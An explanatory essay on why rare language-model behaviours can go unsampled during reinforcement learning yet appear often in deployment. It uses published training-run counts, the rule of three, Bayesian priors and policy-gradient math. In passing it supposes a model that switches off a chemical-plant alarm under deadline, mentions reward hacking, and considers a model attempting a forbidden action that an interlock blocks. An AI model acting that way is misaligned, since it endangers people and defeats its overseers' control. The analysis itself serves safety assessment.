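# Training sample counts versus deployment sample counts for rare model behaviors

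## What training and deployment sample, and how often

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by sampling. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries, and somebody may get an answer that has a probability of one in ten million.

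Developers sample answers the same way during training. They collect the model's answers to many prompts, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. After release, the public draws far more samples than the developers did. A behavior that was too rare to appear in training, and so was never penalized, can appear daily after release.

### How a model learns from its own samples

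Developers usually build a model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, went through 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025). Next comes fine-tuning on demonstrations: the training method stays the same, but the text now consists of examples of the answers developers want. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, the main set held about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. The last stage is reinforcement learning, where the examples come from the model itself. (The order is not sacred. DeepSeek went through the last two stages twice.)

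DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets out the reinforcement learning loop in enough detail to follow. It covers both R1 and R1-Zero, an experimental sibling that skipped the demonstrations. For each training question, R1-Zero produced 16 outputs. A program scored each one by fixed rules: it compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran submitted code against test cases, and it also checked the format. The training algorithm then turned each score r into an "advantage", which measures how the output did against the other 15:

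advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of the rest. Each update is kept modest by a cap on how much changing an output's probability can improve the training objective, and by a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. The updated model then generates new outputs, and the process repeats.

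The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over outputs, given an input. A rollout is one complete output or sequence of actions that the policy produces during training. Policy gradient methods, which include DeepSeek's algorithm, raise the probability of sampled outputs that score above average and lower the probability of those that score below it.

A developer who worries about an unusual situation can write a demonstration of the right response to it. Reinforcement learning, however, scores only the outputs the policy produces on the prompts included in training, which means a rare behavior may never receive a score. Each update changes parameters that all outputs share, so behavior outside the sample may also shift, without any score to guide the change.

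### Rates, counts and the one-in-N threshold

The rate p of a behavior is the probability that one sample shows it, over a stated distribution of inputs. If N samples are drawn in training and M in deployment, the expected number of occurrences is N × p in training and M × p in deployment. For example, at a rate of one in ten million, a million training samples would contain 0.1 occurrences on average, and a billion deployment samples would contain 100.

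At a rate of exactly 1/N, the one-in-N threshold, a behavior is expected to appear once in N training samples. There is still a fair chance that it never appears, so the threshold is not a sharp cutoff. Below it, training will probably never score the behavior, and this becomes more certain as the rate falls.

In practice p changes during training, because every update changes the model, so the N samples come from a long series of slightly different policies. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using 1,024 rollouts per step. At the start, 40.8% of rollouts lacked a valid final answer, or about 418 examples of the same fault in a single step. Over the run the share fell to 2.7%, or about 28 per step. Reinforcement learning is good at repairing this sort of fault because the fault is always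 in the sample. At that batch size, a fault with a rate of one in a million would have appeared about once in a thousand steps, and they trained their chosen model for 460 steps.

Users encounter an unwanted behavior at its residual rate, the rate that remains after training. Developers can measure this rate directly when the behavior is common, but if the rate is below the one-in-N threshold, the training record may contain no instances to measure.

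### Unlikely outputs and rare contexts

A single rate can hide two very different situations. The context of an output is everything about the situation in which the model produces it: the prompt, the tools at hand, the history of the exchange, the stakes. The conditional rate is the probability of the behavior given one particular context. The overall rate is an average of conditional rates, each weighted by how often its context occurs:

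p = Σ (share of samples in context c) × (conditional rate in c)

A behavior that occurs once in a hundred million samples could be an unlikely output in a common context or a likely output in a rare one. For example, a model might insult a user who asks for an ordinary recipe once in a hundred million tries. Or it might reliably switch off an alarm whenever it has administrator rights over a chemical plant and a deadline is close, but be in that position in only one sample in a hundred million. Many real cases will fall between these two, with a fairly unusual context and a behavior that is fairly unusual within it.

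If a behavior is an unlikely output on ordinary prompts, drawing more rollouts on those prompts will eventually produce it, though this takes more compute. But if the behavior appears only in a rare context, more rollouts on ordinary prompts won't help. For example, no number of rollouts on recipe prompts will show a developer how the model behaves in contexts involving chemical plants. A single well-built test prompt might expose the behavior on the first try, but the hard part is finding out which context to build.

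Rare contexts also break the assumption that p is the same in training and deployment. The conditional rate of the behavior within a context may be the same in both, while the context's share of samples differs. If the training prompts omit a context, its share of training samples is exactly zero, however many rollouts each prompt gets, but it can still make up a small share of user requests. Comparing N with M therefore works best for unlikely outputs in contexts that occur in both training and deployment. For rare contexts, the comparison if anything overstates the chance that training samples the behavior.

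The importance of rare failures depends on how much harm a single one can do. In a low-stakes setting, one failure does little harm, so average performance over many uses matters most. If a chatbot gets one recipe in ten million wrong, the defect is tolerable, and its developer can collect complaints and train on them. In a high-stakes setting, the same failure rate can make a system unfit to deploy, because a single failure can do unacceptable or irreversible harm before the developer can learn from it.

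### How many samples training draws

Several published training runs allow a direct count. Zhang and colleagues used 128 prompts per step with 8 rollouts each and kept the model from step 460. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with the help of a search tool and a code interpreter. They drew 256 prompts and 5 trajectories for each, or 1,280 per step, for 500 steps. (A trajectory is a rollout with several actions in it.)

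These are research runs on small models. Larger systems have larger counts, but not vastly larger. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes training a 397-billion-parameter model that operates computer software. A full run has 1,000 updates, each on up to 128 × 16 = 2,048 valid trajectories, and a trajectory may last 100 turns. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from early 2025, drew more samples, about 5.3 million (10,400 steps of 512 outputs). DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time, then split them into 16 batches of 512 and made one policy update per batch. The paper counts each update as a step, so multiplying 10,400 steps by 8,192 outputs would overcount the total as 85 million.

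Sample counts can be very high when samples are easy to generate. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a maze-solving experiment ran for 20,000 steps with 32 tasks per step and 128 rollouts per task. A more compute-intensive version with 256 tasks per step ran for 9,000 steps. Robot training can use far fewer samples. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter planner that directs a robot arm, and the reported version took only 2,304 episodes.

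| Run | Task | Steps × prompts × samples | Total samples (N) | Prompts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Robot planning | 6 × 64 × 6 | 2,304 | 384 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 460 × 128 × 8 | 471,040 | 58,880 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Questions with tools | 500 × 256 × 5 | 640,000 | 128,000 |
| *Qwen-CUA* | Computer use | 1,000 × 128 × 16 | up to 2,048,000 | 128,000 |
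| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero) | Mathematics, code, logic | 10,400 × 32 × 16 | 5,324,800 | 332,800 |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* | Mazes | 20,000 × 32 × 128 | 81,920,000 | 640,000 |
| *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, larger setting | Mazes | 9,000 × 256 × 128 | 294,912,000 | 2,304,000 |

The last column matters as much as the total. Policy gradient methods of this type compare several answers to the same prompt, so the model is trained on far fewer situations than samples, and fewer still when prompts repeat. R1-Zero's 332,800 prompts amount to 1.6 passes through the training set, so its 5.3 million outputs came from about 208,000 different questions. The total is the relevant count when the output itself is unlikely, but if the behavior depends on a rare context, the number of different prompts is.

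None of these counts comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The reports for their flagship models have generally described reinforcement learning without giving step counts or batch sizes, so N for the models most people use is not public. It could well be much larger than anything in the table.

### How many samples deployment draws

In mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day from consumer accounts, or roughly 29,000 a second. This figure comes from *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). In August 2025, OpenAI said that daily messages had passed 3 billion, a count that includes business and education plans, as reported in Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025).

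OpenAI's more recent announcements report numbers of people and tokens instead of messages. The company passed one billion active users in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026), and OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that its products reach over one billion people a week. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. The 2025 counts of three billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users give about 4.3 messages per user per day. If that ratio only held steady, a billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day, or 50,000 a second. This is an extrapolation, so it is less reliable than the 2025 counts.

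Much of the traffic comes from other companies' software, which calls the models directly through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* puts its API traffic at more than 15 billion tokens a minute. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's figure was nearly 32 billion a minute in October 2026, up 40% in three months, and that its Gemini app had passed a billion users. These token counts can't be converted precisely into sample counts, because one API call may contain a single line or a whole code base. None of these figures covers Anthropic's Claude.

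At 29,000 messages a second, ChatGPT's users match the 640,000 rollouts of Kumar and colleagues in about 22 seconds, the run by Zhang and colleagues in 16 seconds, *Qwen-CUA*'s two million trajectories in 71 seconds, and R1-Zero's 5.3 million outputs in about three minutes. They match even the larger maze experiment in less than three hours.

Suppose a behavior occurs once in every 640,000 samples, or about 1.6 times per million. A training run of 640,000 samples should produce it once on average. At the same rate, a deployment with 2.5 billion messages a day should produce it about 3,900 times a day. A behavior ten times rarer has an expected count of 0.1 in training but would still occur about 390 times a day in deployment.

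Frontier developers' undisclosed sample counts would have to be very large to change this comparison. If one of them ran reinforcement learning on a hundred times as many samples as *Qwen-CUA*, about 205 million, ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic would match that count in two hours. Matching a full day of that traffic would take more than 1,200 times *Qwen-CUA*'s count. A run that large is conceivable, but to keep pace, it would have to be repeated for every further day the model stayed in service.

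### Why the ratio is only approximate

All of this treats one message as equal to one rollout, which is wrong in ways that pull in different directions.

A message usually gets one reply, while an agent's trajectory contains many. Liu and colleagues selected 26,052 model responses from their 2,304 robot episodes, about 11 per episode, taking at most 16 from any one. If every *Qwen-CUA* trajectory ran to its limit of 100 turns, the run would contain 205 million turns, and deployment would need two hours to match it instead of 71 seconds. Whether to count turns or trajectories depends on the behavior. A failure that can happen at any turn has many chances per trajectory, while one that requires a long chain of actions has perhaps one chance per trajectory and none in most chat messages.

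Counting tokens avoids this problem. If every R1-Zero output had reached its length limit, the whole training run would have produced about 211 billion tokens, which Google's API now processes in under seven minutes. But the API totals presumably include text that the models read as well as text they write, so generating that many tokens would take longer, by some unknown factor.

Two further corrections favor training. First, ChatGPT offers more than one model and OpenAI replaces them regularly, whereas N is for a single training run. A model with 1% of the traffic would need about 37 minutes to reach 640,000 messages. Second, developers can lower the sampling "temperature", which makes improbable tokens even less likely. Kumar and colleagues, *Qwen-CUA* and R1-Zero all sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a deployed system uses a lower temperature,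 some unlikely outputs will be rarer in deployment than they were in training.

These training runs, however, covered a narrower range of subjects than consumer use does. Zhang and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and R1-Zero's questions came from mathematics, code and logic. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* finds that three-quarters of conversations concern practical guidance, information or writing. UNU reports that 4.2% of messages concern computer programming and 1.9% concern relationships and personal reflection. That 1.9% is nearly 48 million messages a day, in contexts where a training run on competition problems draws no samples.

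A sample can correct a behavior only if that behavior affects the score. Kumar and colleagues gave a trajectory 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a trajectory with a correct answer and an alarming remark halfway through would still have scored 1. Their method does split the credit among a trajectory's segments, but only by how much each segment changed the estimated chance of a correct final answer, so a remark that didn't change that chance would have drawn no penalty. The effective N of that run is therefore close to zero for anything other than correctness. Some outputs are never scored at all. *Qwen-CUA*'s configuration samples 20 candidates per task and keeps 16 valid ones, and Liu and colleagues exclude episodes spoiled by infrastructure failures. These exclusions are sensible, but an action that crashed the surrounding system could escape scoring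 that way.

Models for general use do get broader scoring, in varying proportions. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists 4,096 responses per round of generation for reasoning tasks, another 4,096 for human preference tasks, and 1,024 for tool use. The second reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek's R1 lasted 1,700 steps, but prompts scored for helpfulness or safety were included only in the last 400. Longer training on those scores risked reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without answering better. If the batch size stayed at 512, those 400 steps contained 204,800 samples, about as many messages as ChatGPT's users send in about seven seconds. Only some of those samples received a safety score, because the rest were reasoning problems and helpfulness prompts.

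## What seeing no failures says about the failure rate

Suppose a developer checks ten million rollouts and finds no instance of a certain bad behavior. The rate of that behavior is probably low, but it could be one in twenty million or one in a quadrillion, and deployment is large enough for the difference to matter. The examples below use N = 10⁷ training samples, about twice R1-Zero's count, and M = 10¹² deployment samples, which ChatGPT's users would reach in 400 days at mid-2025 volumes.

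### The chance of missing a behavior

If a sample shows the behavior with probability p, it lacks it with probability 1 − p. The chance that N independent samples all lack it is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np)

The approximation works for small p because the logarithm of 1 − p is then close to −p. At the one-in-N threshold, Np equals 1 and the chance of missing the behavior is e^(−1), or 37%. At three times the threshold, it is e^(−3), or 5%. The expected count in deployment is M × p, so a behavior at the threshold should occur M/N times, which is 100,000 here.

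| Rate p | Chance of no occurrence in 10⁷ training samples | Expected occurrences in 10¹² deployment samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.005% | 1,000,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 5% | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 37% | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 90% | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.9% | 100 |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.999% | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | almost 100% | 0.01 |

A behavior that occurs at a rate between roughly 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁷ per sample will probably be absent from training and present in deployment. The width of that range depends only on M/N, the ratio of deployment samples to training samples. Ten times as many training samples would narrow it from five orders of magnitude to four.

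*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to turn measured failure rates into expected failures at a given query volume. It presents the formula as a first approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions. The expected count doesn't require independence, because expected counts add up even when events are correlated. Correlation does change when the failures happen, so 100,000 failures could be spread over a year or all occur in one afternoon.

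### The rule of three

The same formula shows which rates a clean record rules out. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/N. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, so 3/N is the upper limit on p at 95% confidence. This result is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients. Drug regulators use it too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule can make a side effect that never appeared in trials look more frequent than it is.

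If ten million samples contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is 3 × 10⁻⁷, which still allows 300,000 failures in a deployment of M = 10¹² samples. A developer might instead want 95% confidence that the whole deployment has at least a 95% chance of being free of failures. That requires p to be below about 0.05/M, and showing this takes about 58 × M samples without a failure, or 58 trillion.

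A record of no failures is only as reliable as the checks used to detect them. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether one occurred. If the oracle catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/N to 6/N. In reinforcement learning, the oracle is often just the score, which may cover only the final answer.

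*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this problem in aviation. Its example is a flight system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once every 10¹⁰ hours on average. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years when testing a single copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

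Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method workable. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. Extending that trend to the rate a flight system needs, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Across a million machines, each such fault would cause 200 errors a year.

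Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Language models are easier to test than flight computers, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. But a test sample costs about as much to generate as a deployment sample, so generating 58 × M test samples would cost about as much as 58 deployments, not including the cost of checking the outputs.

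### How the forecast depends on prior belief

The rule of three gives a limit on the rate. To forecast whether deployment will be free of failures, one also needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of p seemed plausible before the samples came in. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(no failures in M, given none in N) = average of (1 − p)^(N+M) / average of (1 − p)^N

where both averages run over the prior.

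A uniform prior treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The averages are then 1/(N+M+1) and 1/(N+1), so the chance of a failure-free deployment is (N+1)/(N+M+1), or about 10⁻⁵. If M equals N, the chance is about one half. Littlewood and Strigini derived the equivalent rule for running time: after a period without failure, the odds of another failure-free period of the same length are 50:50. Someone with no other information who wants a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours must therefore see 10⁹ hours without failure.

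The uniform prior is a strong assumption about models, although it sounds neutral. It puts 90% of the probability on failure rates above one in ten, and only one part in a trillion on rates below 10⁻¹². That may be reasonable for formatting errors in a model that has had little training, but it is a strange assumption about how often a chatbot insults someone who asks for a recipe.

A log-uniform prior instead gives each factor of ten the same probability. If it runs from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1, the rate is as likely to lie between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ as between 0.1 and 1. Ten million clean samples rule out most of the range above 10⁻⁷, which leaves about eight factors of ten. Five of those lie above 10⁻¹², where deployment would probably produce a failure. The chance of at least one failure is therefore roughly five eighths, or 62.5%, and the exact calculation gives about 65%.

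This prior assumes that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the rate, which seems true of most strange behaviors. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose the lower end of the range. Moving that end to 10⁻²⁰ cuts the chance of a failure to 39%, and moving it to 10⁻¹³ raises the chance to 86%. The training record doesn't help with the choice, because ten million samples would almost certainly contain no failures at any of these rates.

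One could also put half of the prior probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, to allow for the possibility that training removed the behavior completely. If the other half is spread uniformly between zero and one, the chance of any failure in a trillion samples, after ten million clean ones, drops to about one in ten million. Most rates in the uniform half would produce frequent failures, so seeing none in ten million samples shifts almost all of the probability to a rate of zero.

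Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, warn that a prior that looks pessimistic before testing can give optimistic forecasts afterwards. They fix the probability that the failure rate is zero and look for the least favorable way to distribute the remaining probability. The worst case puts all of it on a single rate, low enough for testing to miss but high enough to matter in deployment. With these values of N and M, that rate is about one in a hundred billion. The ten million clean samples then provide almost no evidence either way, and the chance of a failure in deployment is about 50%.

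| Prior belief about the rate | Chance of at least one failure in 10¹² samples, after 10⁷ clean ones |
|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 99.999% |
| Log-uniform from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 | 65% |
| Half on exactly zero, half on the worst single rate | 50% |
| Half on exactly zero, half log-uniform from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 | 22% |
| Half on exactly zero, half uniform | 0.00001% |

So the same ten million samples can support any conclusion from near-certain failure to near-certain safety. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a median time to failure of a million hours. In one version, the assessor must have believed before the test that the system had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, so the test raised that chance only to 50%.

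There are two approaches to this problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information to form the prior, and cautions that a deliberately conservative estimate can cause problems in later calculations. For example, a developer who treats the upper limit of 3/N as the actual rate will plan for 300,000 failures that may never happen. The other approach, used by Strigini and Povyakalo, derives worst-case forecasts from the few beliefs that an assessor can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends it to the chance of future operation without failure. An estimate based on all the available information is more useful when the stakes are low, but the worst case is hard to ignore when they are high, and here it allows very little confidence.

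### Whether a rate can be exactly zero

The chance that software will run without failure over any period is at least the probability that it can never fail. This "probability of perfection" is attractive to engineers who can't test long enough. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, define perfection as the absence of critical failures under any amount of use. They consider the claim plausible only for extremely simple designs that engineers have analyzed extensively. Their example is Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has two protection systems. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim perfection for it. Such a claim might have been possible for the secondary system because it was simple and hard-wired.

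A model with billions of learned parameters is far from simple in this sense. More fundamentally, a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so at a temperature of 1 every finite output is possible, though some may have a probability like 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Some deployed systems cut off the least likely tokens, which makes some outputs impossible. But a behavior such as giving dangerous advice can take countless forms, and the cutoff would have to block all of them to rule the behavior out.

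A failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, call software "quasi-perfect" if its failure rate is too low to matter over the lifetime of all its copies. For a reactor protection system that faces 100 demands in 50 years, a rate of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failures. The same chance over a trillion samples requires a rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. Testing is a poor way to establish that the rate is zero, because a run without failures is also consistent with a tiny rate. Zhao and colleagues cite their earlier result that, in the worst case, even an infinite run of successes does not increase confidence in perfection.

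Simple software around the model is more likely to be perfect than the model itself. Littlewood and Rushby prove a bound for a system that fails only if both of its channels fail. If the complex channel fails at a known rate and the simple one has a known probability of being imperfect, the system's failure probability per demand is at most the product of the two. Suppose a model attempts a forbidden action at a rate of 10⁻⁷, and a simple interlock meant to block it has a 1% chance of containing a flaw. The bound is then 10⁻⁹, or at most 1,000 expected failures in a trillion samples. That figure averages over a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of up to 100,000 expected failures. The method also needs an action that simple software can recognize, such as opening a valve, so it helps much less against bad advice.

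### Failure types that nobody has seen

Many failures will be of kinds that nobody thought to look for. The Good-Turing estimate of their combined rate is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample size.

Suppose reviewers sort the failures in a million outputs by type and find 12 types that occurred only once. The estimated probability that a later output shows a failure type missing from that sample is 12 in 1,000,000. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that would be 30,000 such outputs a day.

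The estimate works because types seen once and types not yet seen tend to have similar rates. A type with rate pᵢ stays unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N, so unseen types contribute the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^N to the failure rate on average. The expected number of types seen exactly once is the sum of Npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1), and dividing it by N gives almost the same expression. The estimate therefore doesn't require knowing the individual rates or the number of types.

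The estimate doesn't show how severe the 30,000 daily failures are, or whether they belong to a few dozen types or to thousands. Because a count of 12 is small, chance alone could easily put the figure off by a third. The estimate also depends on how reviewers sort failures, since those who use finer types will find more that occur only once. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is zero, which should not be taken literally.

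### How many samples count for the final model

These formulas assume N independent samples from the deployed model, on the inputs it will receive in deployment. Training samples meet none of these conditions. Their effective N is how many samples meeting all three conditions would provide the same evidence, and it can be much smaller than the number of rollouts.

Rollouts that share a prompt can fail together, so the effective sample size can be smaller than the number of rollouts. Ten million rollouts in groups of 16 cover 625,000 prompts. If a behavior has an overall rate of 10⁻⁷ and is equally likely on every prompt, the chance of missing it is 37%. If instead one prompt in ten million triggers it every time, the chance of missing it is 94%, because the sample probably contains no such prompt. The expected count is one in both cases, but in the second it comes from a small chance of seeing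 16 failures at once. In the second case, the effective N is 625,000, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁷. Good-Turing estimates need the same correction, which means counting the types that appear on only one prompt and dividing by the number of prompts.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use a model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. If failures are rare, the probability of seeing none in N tests is about e^(−(1−λ)Np), so the effective N is (1 − λ) × N. With λ at 0.9, 1,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 100 independent tests.

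They also found that more clean tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. In their baseline example, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is below 10⁻⁴. Confidence rises at first as clean tests accumulate. But a very long clean run is also evidence that the tests are all easy in the same way or that the oracle is missing failures. If the assessor gives any credence to the tests being positively correlated, worst-case confidence eventually falls. It levels off instead if the assessor starts with some belief that the failure rate is zero.

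The failure rate also depends on the mix of inputs. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resemble the first test nine times out of ten would see about 87% correct answers, while one with the opposite mix would see about 59%. The effect can be much larger for rare failures. If one deployment message in a million comes from a context that training omitted, the model could in principle fail on every such message. Training data alone then can't show that the overall failure rate is below one in a million, no matter how many rollouts there are. Zhao also distinguishes testing to find faults, which favors hard or suspicious cases, from testing to estimate reliability, which has to match real use. Training prompts are usually closer to the first kind.

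Finally, most rollouts came from earlier versions of the policy. If only R1-Zero's last round of 8,192 outputs counts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7 failures in 10,000 outputs. Even those outputs came before the last updates, so strictly the effective N for the final model is zero. If the policy barely changed near the end, it is reasonable to count more outputs. Counting the last tenth of the run, about 530,000 outputs, gives an upper limit of 5.6 in a million before any correction for grouped prompts.

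A developer who uses older samples has to argue that later updates did not make the behavior more likely. Safety engineers have formal versions of this argument. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for reusing evidence about a self-driving system after the system has changed, assuming that the change was an improvement. In reinforcement learning, that assumption is reasonable for behaviors that the score measures, but it has little support for a behavior that never appeared. Littlewood and Strigini raise the same worry about ordinary bug fixes, because a bad fix can introduce a new fault and there is no limit on how much worse it can make the program.

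A developer can avoid the version problem by freezing the final model and drawing new samples from it, preferably one per prompt and on prompts that resemble real use. Two decades after their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that more of the doubt now concerned whether the test setup and the oracle could be trusted. Ten million well-checked samples of this kind would restore the limit of 3 × 10⁻⁷, but only until the next update to the model.

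## How policy-gradient updates shrink as a behavior gets rarer

Each time training penalizes a bad output, that output becomes less likely, so it takes longer to be sampled and penalized again. Policy gradient methods therefore remove common failures quickly and rare ones very slowly. A failure rate can fall from one in ten to one in a thousand early in a run, but reducing it from one in a million to one in ten million may take more updates than the whole run contains.

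### The expected gradient on one output

A language model computes a number, the logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The math is simplest if a whole answer counts as a single choice and every possible output has its own logit z. The probability of output a is then

p(a) = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b)

and the average reward, which is the quantity that training maximizes, is J = Σ_b p(b) × r(b). Raising z_a slightly raises p(a) at a rate of p(a) × (1 − p(a)) and lowers every other p(b) at a rate of p(a) × p(b). Adding up what these changes do to J gives the expected gradient:

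∂J/∂z_a = p(a) × (r(a) − J)

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) starts its analysis from the equation ∂J/∂θ(a) = p(a)(r(a) − J), where θ(a) is the logit of output a, p(a) is its probability, r(a) is its reward, and J is the average reward. The update raises the logit if the output's reward is above average and lowers it if the reward is below average. The factor p(a) makes the change proportional to how often the model produces the output, because an output with a probability of one in a billion accounts for about a billionth of the average reward, and eliminating it would barely improve J.

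### Why the rate falls as 1/t

Suppose the model chooses between a good output and a bad one that scores D less, and let p be the probability of the bad one. The bad output then scores (1 − p) × D below average, or about D if p is small. Its gradient is about −pD, and an update with step size h lowers its logit by about hpD. A small drop in the logit lowers a small probability by the same fraction, which brings in p a second time:

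dp/dt ≈ −hDp²

Here t counts updates. (The good output's logit also rises, which doubles the speed if there is only one good output. With K equally likely good outputs the factor is 1 + 1/K, so ignoring it is reasonable when many answers are acceptable.) It follows that 1/p grows by hD with every update, so

p(t) ≈ 1 / (1/p₀ + hDt)

where p₀ is the starting rate. Halving the rate means doubling 1/p, which takes 1/(hDp₀) updates. The table sets hD to 1 and uses R1-Zero's 10,400 updates as an example of a run length.

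| Starting rate | Updates needed to halve it | Rate after 10,400 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1,000,000,000 | 0.001% below 10⁻⁹ |

The absolute numbers are only illustrative, because they depend on h and D, and because a real network has no separate logit for each output. But the ratio between the rows doesn't depend on h or D. Halving a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes a million times as many updates as halving a rate of 10⁻³.

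The first two rows end up at almost the same rate because, once hDt is much larger than 1/p₀, p is about 1/(hDt) regardless of the starting rate. If each update uses one sample and hD is 1, p is about 1/N after N samples, which is the one-in-N threshold. In this model, even a behavior that is penalized every time it is sampled falls only to about that threshold, because training then produces few further examples to penalize. That would leave about M/N occurrences in deployment. Averaging each update over a batch of B samples raises the remaining rate to about B/N, unless the developer also raises the step size.

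### What the proofs cover

A 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues proves the 1/t decline for two or more outputs, assuming exact gradients, rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate logit for every output. At a step size of 2/5, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the best output's lowest probability during training. For large enough t and step sizes up to 1, the paper also proves that the shortfall is at least Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. With one good and one bad output, the shortfall is pΔ, where p is the probability of the bad output, so p is at least Δ/(6t).

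*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) proves that convergence is slower than exponential for any constant step size, however large. It also gives an adaptive step size that makes convergence exponential.

The constant c in the upper bound matters because the factor p(a) also slows the learning of rare good outputs. Mei and colleagues ran an example with three outputs that had rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best output started at a probability of 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved toward the second-best output and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

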